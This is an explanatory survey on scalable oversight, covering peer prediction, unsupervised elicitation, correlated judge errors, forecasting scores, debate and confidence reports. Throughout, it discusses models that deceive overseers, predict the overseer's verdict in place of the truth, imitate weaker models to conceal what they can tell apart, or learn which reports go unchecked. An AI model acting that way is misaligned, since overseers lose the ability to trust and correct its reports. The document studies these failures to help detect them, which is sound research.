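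Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Each participant either reports its private answer or changes it by some fixed rule. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Others can give the same scores, for example if every model swapped the words "buggy" and "sound" and the expert knew. A second theorem allows starting beliefs to differ by a limited amount. Honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pool of participants and experts is large enough and drawn from the same population. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

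The theorems also don't cover a model that ignores its private answer and works from something else, as a human simulator does. Suppose the overseer, when forced to give a verdict, goes by how tidy the code looks and calls half the programs buggy. Two models that predict this verdict perfectly will give the same answers on all 100 programs. If the expert can judge tidiness, neither model's answer helps it predict the other's, so both models score zero. If the expert is too weak to judge tidiness, it can predict each model's answer perfectly from the other's, and both models score one bit, three times as much as the honest pair.

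### Weak experts and strong liars

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to check the results. In the training experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters restored less.

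One test of detection used two copies of a model, one prompted to be honest and the other to deceive, and measured how well the scores distinguished the two. Judges that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and its resistance to deception tended to grow as the gap widened.

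Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on informants' testimony more than a capable one, who can work out most of a case alone. An honest informant therefore helps the weak juror more, and a lying one does more damage, which makes their scores easier to tell apart. The explanation is plausible, but a juror who depends on testimony will also struggle to notice when two informants share a mistaken source.

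The trend has exceptions. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy above the deceptive one on 80% of questions when both were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, and on only 54% when both were copies of the expert itself. But when Qwen2.5-3B was the expert and the copies were of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, it scored the honest copy higher on only 44% of questions.

The proportion of liars also matters. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, liars scored higher than honest models once they made up half the group. With the 360-million-parameter expert, honest models mostly still scored higher.

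The method is worse at separating right answers from honest mistakes. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, while a 7-billion-parameter judge that rated answers directly reached 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. The correlation between a subject's average score and its average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

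### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for mutual predictability within one model, across many questions. Their method gives the model a set of unlabelled claims and searches for true-or-false labels that maximise

α × (sum of log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims)) − (number of contradictions).

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow one concept the model has learned. The second part penalises labels that break a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

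Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so the search builds the set gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total improves. Early in the search it sometimes keeps a worse set, which helps it recover from a bad start.

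Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels. The models were about one percentage point less accurate than models trained on correct labels, both at checking maths solutions (77.0% against 78.1%) and at spotting common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%). At guessing an author's gender from blog posts, the method reached 80% accuracy and people reached 60%, so the labels can contain information that human overseers lack. Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model built from the method's labels. On average, it matched an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

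The method can only find concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, without telling the model, the method did no better than guessing.

Mutual predictability may not explain the good results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues got most of the gains with methods that use less compute and don't explicitly optimise mutual predictability. On two of the datasets, taking the model's first guesses, removing contradictions and training on the result was nearly enough. When they ran the original code on pairs of chat answers, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%.

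Coherent labels also don't show that anything is known. If, for each of 100 future coin tosses, the claim "this coin will land heads" is labelled true and "this coin will land tails" is labelled false, the labels contain no contradictions and each is easy to predict from the others. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found a similar problem in related methods that need less compute. On its mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, described earlier, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores for every method tested, where 50% would mean equal confidence on both.

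In an online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, one researcher wanted papers on elicitation to report calibration, arguing that people can't rely on the outputs otherwise. Another replied that elicitation would be very useful even without calibration. This researcher argued that developers don't trust the probabilities that classifiers output, and instead measure false alarms and choose a cut-off that keeps them tolerable. The researcher added that calibration is hard to establish because it is hard to collect test cases similar enough to real ones.

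The first commenter worried that an overconfident reward model would give high rewards to answers it was unsure about, and that a model in training would exploit this. The reply was that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant makes it more confident without changing which answer it prefers, so the real danger is ranking bad answers above good ones. That is right for uniform overconfidence, but a reward model that is overconfident only on questions it can't judge is a different problem. The first commenter acknowledged that correcting it would require some true answers.

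Telling the coin from the program requires probabilities, because a cut-off would sort both into "yes" or "no". The second commenter suggested getting them from an uncalibrated method by eliciting a verdict on a claim about the probability itself. The method should label "the chance of heads is between 45% and 55%" true, and it should label "the chance that this program has a bug is between 45% and 55%" false if the model has detected the bug. This works only if the method finds the model's own belief, because a human simulator would label both claims true.

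### When models agree without knowing

All of these methods assume that models rarely agree for reasons other than the truth, but models learn from much of the same text. To test whether models agree even when no answer is correct, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. After correcting for how often each model chose each letter, some pairs had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) as high as 0.35. At that score, two models that chose all four letters equally often would match about 51 times in 100, compared with 25 if they chose independently.

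An overseer could mix questions about future coin tosses into a test as a control, then subtract any excess agreement between the models on those questions. This would correct for agreement caused by quirks of format, but not for agreement caused by a shared misconception about timing faults, which would only show up on questions about timing faults.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

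κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and the maximum is 1.

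Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with full confidence. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3, so we would expect them to agree on 65.3%. If instead both are right on 70 and give the same wrong answer on 8, they agree on 78%, and κ is 0.37. Calculating κ requires an answer key, so an overseer can measure it only on questions someone can already answer.

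Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 71% of answers from a small Qwen model and 67% from a much larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance.

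Newer models show strong dependence too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each agreed with the reference label 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

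n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this formula, the three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker open models, each prompted in two ways, gave ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, which are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked as making the same error. If 4% of labels were wrong, each judge agreed with 92% of the labels, and the judges' real mistakes were independent, their measured errors would still have a correlation of 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random barely changed their estimate, but they checked this only for the ten weaker judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect. Mistakes that judges share are harder to distinguish from label errors when the judges are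 more accurate.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably help. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the error correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

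Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models without an answer key. They measure how much space a compression program saves when it compresses two models' texts together, which depends on how many patterns the texts share. Among 38 models, even the pairs whose texts differed most by this measure agreed on wrong answers more than chance would explain, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

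How much we can learn from agreement between models also depends on the form of the question, because when there are only two options, any two wrong answers match. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

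When mistakes can take many forms, agreement between models is better evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had several models help choose among twelve solutions to each reasoning problem. Choosing by agreement across models gave better answers than any other method that didn't use the answer key, on every benchmark that wasn't already nearly solved. For the buggy program, an overseer should ask each model which line is at fault. Two models guessing among forty thousand lines would almost never name the same one, so a match would mean that something in the code had led both to it. The line might still be harmless and look suspicious to any model trained on the same textbooks, but the overseer would have a single line to test.

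## Checking outcomes and helping the overseer judge

The most direct way to tell ignorance from unpredictability is to get more information and see whether the doubt shrinks. For example, when two models' answers point to the same line of code, the overseer can test that line instead of comparing more answers. Some information arrives on its own, as when a program crashes or a country votes. The overseer can also pay experts to test a program for a week. If the overseer can't wait for an outcome or pay for tests, they can get help judging the answer, such as a critique of it or a debate between two models.

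Waiting for the outcome isn't enough to tell whether the overseer could have predicted it, because even a coin toss has a known result afterwards. Outcomes show that something could have been known earlier only if someone's forecasts, made beforehand, turn out more accurate than the overseer's over many questions.

### What a better score proves

The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, mixes several things together. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) credits a 1973 paper by Murphy with separating them:

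Brier score = base uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

To calculate the parts, group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave.

- Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all questions that turn out "yes". It is the score of someone who always answers b.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's share of "yes" and b. It is high if the forecaster sorts the questions into groups that turn out differently.
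- Calibration error is the average squared distance between the probability stated for a group and the group's actual share of "yes".

Suppose half of a large batch of programs are buggy. The overseer gives each program in one half of the batch a 90% chance of being buggy and each program in the other half a 10% chance, but 60% of the first group and 40% of the second turn out to be buggy. The model splits the batch into two different halves and gives chances of 80% and 20%, and the actual shares are 90% and 10%.

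| Forecaster | Base uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Overseer, corrected to 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model's lead over the overseer is 0.23, but 0.09 of that comes from the overseer's exaggerated forecasts. The overseer could correct the exaggeration without learning anything new about any program, so a fair comparison uses the corrected forecasts. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) describes a corrected forecast of this kind as making the best use of the information in the original.

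The remaining lead of 0.14 is a lower bound on the knowledge gap, measured in squared error. Someone who had both sets of forecasts could score 0.10 by copying the model's, so the best use of both would score 0.10 or better. Correcting the model's own forecasts to 90% and 10% raises the bound to 0.15. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in the same way, so the calculation also works with the log score. The corrected forecasts then score 0.971 bits per program for the overseer and 0.469 for the model, so the knowledge gap is at least 0.502 bits.

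The true gap can be much larger than the bound. In the example of the switch and the wiring diagram, the overseer and the model each score 0.25 alone, so their scores give a bound of zero, even though they would score zero if they combined their information. A model may also have information that it leaves out of its forecasts.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, points out that a good score proves little without a comparison. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without distinguishing between the questions. In a batch where half the programs are buggy, a model would need to be right 95% of the time, and 95% confident in each answer, to get the same score.

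Even an improvement in resolution may come from less noise rather than new information, because forecasters would give different answers to the same evidence on different days. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a model with several scoring rules as the reward and estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, more information or less noise. Training on the Brier score mostly added information, while much of the gain from the log score came from reducing noise. An overseer can remove some of their own noise by judging each program several times and averaging the results, and should do so before concluding that the model has more information.

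The bound also requires enough outcomes. *Foresight Arena* (2026) derives a similar result for prediction markets, where a model's edge over a well-calibrated price is its extra resolution minus its calibration error. The predicted edge over busy markets is only 0.01 to 0.03. If the difference in score between two forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, it takes about 400 questions for an edge of 0.02 to reach twice its standard error. Those questions should be a random sample of the ones the overseer cares about, and the model must not have seen the answers in its training data.

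### Models against expert forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points. The points are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome, so the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did in 2025, and about 0.3% less in the summer of 2026. Individual people still held the top four places in the 2026 tournament, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best.

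ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and extrapolated that language models would catch up in November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, and that a system from Cassi AI ranked above them on prediction-market questions. However, the human forecasts all date from 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts from two years earlier.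 Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market's price for each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) therefore examines how much their forecasts add to that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many at once. This comparison is slightly unfair because it uses the price on the due date, and the forecasters were given only the earlier one. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard also did no better than the earlier price. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, the organisers' own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

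An overseer can make the same mistake by giving the model their own notes and then being impressed by its answer. To judge that answer, the overseer has to compare it with their own forecast from the same notes.

### Why a poor score proves less

In 2025, the professionals did significantly better than the bots on the same questions, so part of the bots' remaining error was due to ignorance. Someone who saw only the bots' results might have attributed that error to luck. Within about a year, the bots had nearly caught up. The near-tie in 2026 is just as hard to interpret as the bots' results alone were, because both teams may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or both may lack the same facts.

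Predictive skill shows that something about the outcomes could be known, since somebody knew it. A lack of skill may mean that the model doesn't have the information, though somebody else might, or that it has the information and doesn't report it. Young showed that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the source of the data, so ten thousand more outcomes of the wrong kind might not reduce it at all.

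*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a matching result for tests of behaviour in general. The theory describes each party by the inputs it can't tell apart. Suppose two programs differ only in a line that makes one of them buggy. A model that can't tell them apart has to give both the same answer, so an evaluator who asks about both will catch a mistake. A model that can tell them apart can answer correctly, but it can also give both the same answer and so behave exactly like a model that can't.

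Tests can therefore show that a model can tell two cases apart, but not that it can't. If the model gives 99% for the buggy program and 1% for the sound one, and keeps doing so across many such pairs, it can tell buggy programs from sound ones. If it gives 50% for both, the overseer learns nothing about whether it can, unless the overseer assumes that the model is cooperating. Asking harder questions doesn't help if the model is perfectly imitating a weaker one, because an evaluator who sees only behaviour can't distinguish the two.

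The proof is idealised. It assumes that a model carries no memory from one question to the next, and it shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any model could work it out. A real model that imitated a weaker one would probably make slips, although Mahran notes that these wouldn't prove concealment, since the model might just be honest and have unusual weaknesses. The floor also applies only to telling inputs apart, which is less than competence, since a program that copies its input back can distinguish every input and may be unable to do anything else.

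Mahran proposes improving the evaluator. Outcomes and expert checks do this by helping the overseer distinguish programs that looked alike on the grading sheet. They can raise the lower bound on how much is predictable, but they can't provide an upper bound.

### Help from critics and debaters

For many questions, the outcome won't be known in time, so the overseer has to judge without it. One aid is critique, where a model points out possible faults in an answer. Another is debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018, where two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won.

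*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with code. One model has written a large change to a program, and a second model, the reviewer, says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The first model cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

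If such help moves an overseer from 50% towards the right answer, the 50% reflected ignorance. But the overseer's confidence alone isn't enough to establish this. Suppose that help moves an overseer from 50% to 90% confidence in one answer or the other on every program. The overseer's entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits whether or not the help was good. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if the overseer is then right 90% of the time, but worsens to 0.41 if the overseer is right only half the time. Developers can tell these cases apart only on questions with verified answers.

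Questions that are known to be pure chance can serve as a control. The chance has to be hard to spot, because an overseer who recognises a coin toss will stay at 50% whatever the debaters argue. A developer could write a long program that draws a random number when it launches and fails for half of the possible numbers, then have two models debate whether it will fail tomorrow. If the debate works well, the models will point out the random number and the overseer will answer 50%. If overseers instead end up 80% confident in either direction, the debate has made them more confident without good reason, and their average Brier score on these programs will be 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50%. A similar rise in confidence on ordinary programs would then be only weak evidence that the overseers' doubt came from ignorance.

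The control detects confidence that has no basis, but not help that leads people to the wrong answer when a right one was available.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested what happens when people know the model's answer and know that it is usually right. They used two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Few participants could answer the questions unaided, but all the questions had verified answers, so any doubt about them was ignorance.

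In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. Accuracy rose from about 56% to about 70%, but people would have reached 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly, which were right on three of the four questions. On average, the conversation shifted people's views enough to take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 82% when it was correct and 69% when it was wrong, so it helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones but also persuaded them a good deal either way.

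Showing people arguments for both sides made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. It did make them less inclined to follow the model, and more accurate on the questions where it was wrong. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a planned test, though Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same pattern with language models as judges. People who read both sides also had worse Brier scores, probably because confidently deferring to the model improves the score when the model is right three times out of four.

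The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. The list didn't help, as accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful.

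Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims leading up to it. Most claims in a wrong answer can be true, so people who search diligently may confirm many of them.

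Ten other people worked without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen the model's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but their results suggest that searching could settle many of these questions, and that seeing the model's answer first may have made people search less well. An easy precaution is to have overseers do some research and record their own judgement before they see the model's answer.

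Both studies used old models, and neither tested a debate with several rounds. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method of assistance had helped human judges more than showing them a modern frontier model's answer.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate works by narrowing a dispute to something a person can check, which assumes that the honest side can find the flaw in the other side's argument. Experiments by Barnes in 2020 showed that the honest side sometimes can't, which is called the **obfuscated arguments problem**. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into a long series of difficult steps, one of which is false. Both debaters may know that there is a flaw without being able to say where. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

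One solution is to require a written argument that answers every plausible objection in advance, but for forty thousand lines of code it would be enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, prover-estimator debate.

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says that it is too high or too low.
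4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until it reaches one that a person can judge.

In the older form of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In this one Alice has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, and if neither of them can locate the false step, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, with not much more computation than Alice uses. Hiding a flaw so well that even she can't find it therefore no longer helps her. (Bob's probabilities describe what two debaters with limited computation can work out. They say nothing about whether the steps are unpredictable.)

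An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires all of 1,000 independent claims to be true. If each has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion is 90% likely, but at 99.9% it is 37% likely. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so Bob can defeat the argument even if it is correct. An argument that a program works because it passes a large and varied set of tests is more stable, because doubt about any one test doesn't overturn the conclusion.

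If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the judge will reject the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and it probably is for a developer deciding whether to release a program. But a lost debate therefore doesn't show that a claim is false, let alone that nobody could know whether it is true.

The theorem has other limits. It covers only yes-or-no questions for which a checkable proof exists whichever answer is right, so it doesn't cover tomorrow's coin toss. It describes how ideal players would behave, and training may not produce such players. An early version of the paper also had an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, but the current version corrects it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that inferring honesty from success in debate depends on further assumptions about training and deployment,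 and that even honest debaters may use the transcript to disclose information they shouldn't.

### Choosing ten programs out of a hundred

Suppose an overseer must decide today which of 100 programs to launch tomorrow, and can have only ten of them tested first. The overseer thinks each one has a 50% chance of failing. As before, launching a program that fails loses 100 and holding back any program loses 20, so launching is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 20%.

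The model gives a probability of 5% for 20 of the programs, 95% for another 20, and 50% for the other 60. For 30 of those 60, the outcome depends on whether the program has an ordinary bug, which testing would reveal. The other 30 will each draw a random number at launch that determines whether they fail, so no test can predict the result. Suppose the model's figures are accurate.

| Programs | Model's estimate | Average loss, no test | Average loss after a test | Saved by the test |
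|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 95% | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 30, ordinary bug | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30, random number | 50% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

An overseer guided only by their own doubt has no reason to test one program over another, and ten tests chosen at random save 40 on average. Testing ten programs that the model is unsure about saves 50. Testing ten with possible ordinary bugs saves 100, but to find them the overseer has to know which doubts a test could resolve. Before running a test, it helps to ask what result would settle the question. The overseer needn't be certain that a test would settle it, because a program at 50% is a better choice than one at 5% whenever the chance of settling it is above 40%.

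The model's estimates are worth more than all ten tests, since they let the overseer launch 20 programs at a loss of 5 each instead of holding them back at a loss of 20 each, which saves 300. But this saving depends on the estimates being accurate. If they carried no information, half of the 20 programs would fail, and launching them all would lose 1,000, compared with 400 for holding them back.

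So it may be worth using four of the ten tests on randomly chosen programs from the 20 that the model rates at 5%, and holding back the rest of that group if two or more of the four turn out to be faulty. Compared with using all ten tests on possible ordinary bugs, this costs about 27 if the model's estimates are accurate and saves about 450 if they are worthless. The overseer should run the four tests unless the chance that the estimates are worthless is below about 6%. Tests on the programs rated at 95% can wait, because the overseer would have held those back anyway.

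## What an honest confidence report should say

A single probability doesn't show whether more information would change it. In the example of the 100 programs, the model gave each of 60 programs a 50% chance of failing, and the overseer couldn't tell from that figure which ones were worth testing.

Suppose instead that the model gives a program a 95% chance of failing, and the overseer reads the code and sees nothing wrong. The model may have found a timing fault that the overseer can't recognise, or it may be mistaken, and the overseer can't check which. If the overseer also expects the program to fail, the model may only be predicting the overseer's opinion, which is what training on verdicts rewards. Asking for honesty in the formal sense described earlier wouldn't help, because it requires the model to give its most probable answer but not its confidence.

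### A report in three parts

A fuller report would give the model's own probability, how much the model expects a named investigation (here, a week of testing) to change that probability, and what the model expects the overseer to believe.

| Program | Model's probability of failure | After a week of testing | Overseer's estimate, as the model predicts it | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
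| Draws a random number at launch | 50% | 50% | 50% | Plan for both outcomes |
| May have an ordinary bug that nobody has found | 50% | 99% or 1% | 50% | Run the test |
| Has a bug the model has noticed | 99% | 99% | 50% | Ask for the faulty line |
| Seems to have a timing fault the overseer can't recognise | 95% | 99%, or 1% about one time in 25 | 5% | Test it, however sure the overseer feels |

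In the second part, the model should give the chance of each test result and its probability of failure after each one, since "more testing might help" is too vague. For the possible ordinary bug, it might give the test a 50% chance of finding a fault, and put the probability of failure at 99% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to the current one, as they do here: 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. If every possible result would raise the probability, the model should have raised it already.

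The average squared change is 0.49², or 0.24. The total uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.25, so the model predicts that the test will remove nearly all of the uncertainty. For the random number, the expected change is zero. These figures depend on the model's own predictions, and a model that has misread the code may wrongly predict that a test would be useless.

The overseer can score all three parts with a proper scoring rule. The overseer can score the probability against what happens, and the forecasts about testing against the test results and what happens afterwards. The programs to test should be picked at random after the model has reported, because otherwise the model may learn which reports nobody checks. The overseer can score the prediction of their estimate against the estimate itself, as long as they wrote it down before reading the report, so this part can be scored even when nobody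 will learn the truth.

That convenience is also risky, because an overseer with nothing better available may score the first part against their own verdict, which would make it a second copy of the third part. On questions with no outcome, the first part should earn no reward. Its honesty on those questions then depends on whether habits learned on checkable questions carry over.

A human simulator would give the same figure for the first and third parts. The informative cases are those where the two figures differ and the outcome later becomes known. If the model gives a 95% chance of failure for each of 20 programs and predicts that the overseer would give 5%, about 19 of them should fail. If only one fails, the overseer was right and the model's disagreements were unfounded.

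### Early evidence that models can assess themselves

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested the first part of such a report on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one method, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was true. In another, the model learned to predict from the question alone how often its answers would be right, a figure called P(IK), for "I know". The training data came from sampling 30 answers to each question.

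Both methods worked fairly well on familiar kinds of task. On new kinds, P(IK) still helped separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated.

P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model had the higher average on the questions only it got right, but the differences were small, so much of the signal seems to reflect how hard the question was rather than what the particular model knew.

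Another of their examples is closer to the second part of the report. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when the model was first given a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which suggests that the original doubt came from ignorance. But the model produced the 78% only after it had the article, and an overseer needs a forecast of the rise before deciding whether to look for one. Hints that led to wrong answers also partly fooled the model.

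Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't distinguish the truth from what people say. That distinction separates the first part of the report from the third.

### Confidence that pointed the wrong way

In March 2026, Mason and Anand reported that four open models stated higher confidence in fabricated answers than in correct ones. The models were versions of OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Stated confidence detected correct answers with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

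An AUC that low is still informative, because someone who trusted the least confident answers most would have scored 0.64 to 0.72. That isn't far below the 0.757 that Mason and Anand got from token entropy, the model's uncertainty about each successive piece of text. But an overseer couldn't safely rely on the reversal, because it might not hold for another model or kind of question.

The experiment with token entropy put 200 questions to each model.

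| Questions | Number | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts in geography, science, history and maths | 80 | Knowable |
| True but implausible facts, such as that wombat droppings are cube-shaped | 20 | Knowable |
| Invented people and papers | 25 | Unknowable |
| Invented historical events | 25 | Unknowable |
| Future, private or impossible matters | 25 | Unknowable |
| Invented citations | 25 | Unknowable |

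The 0.757 measures how well entropy separates the two classes, but those classes aren't ignorance and unpredictability. Anyone with a good library catalogue could confirm that an invented paper doesn't exist. Only the 25 questions about future, private or impossible matters come close to unpredictability, and even those cover what is in the next room, which someone could find out by looking.

Mason and Anand then asked how much an overseer gains by using these signals to choose which answers to check. When a check exposed a made-up answer, they replaced it with an abstention. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. The top and bottom rows below are calculated as if checking a wrong answer always corrected it.

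| How the overseer chooses answers to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |
| Perfectly | 85.8% | 95.8% | 100% |

At the smallest budget, about 59% of the answers selected by entropy were wrong, compared with 24% of all answers. Selecting answers this way helps an overseer with little time find errors faster, but it misses most of the errors.

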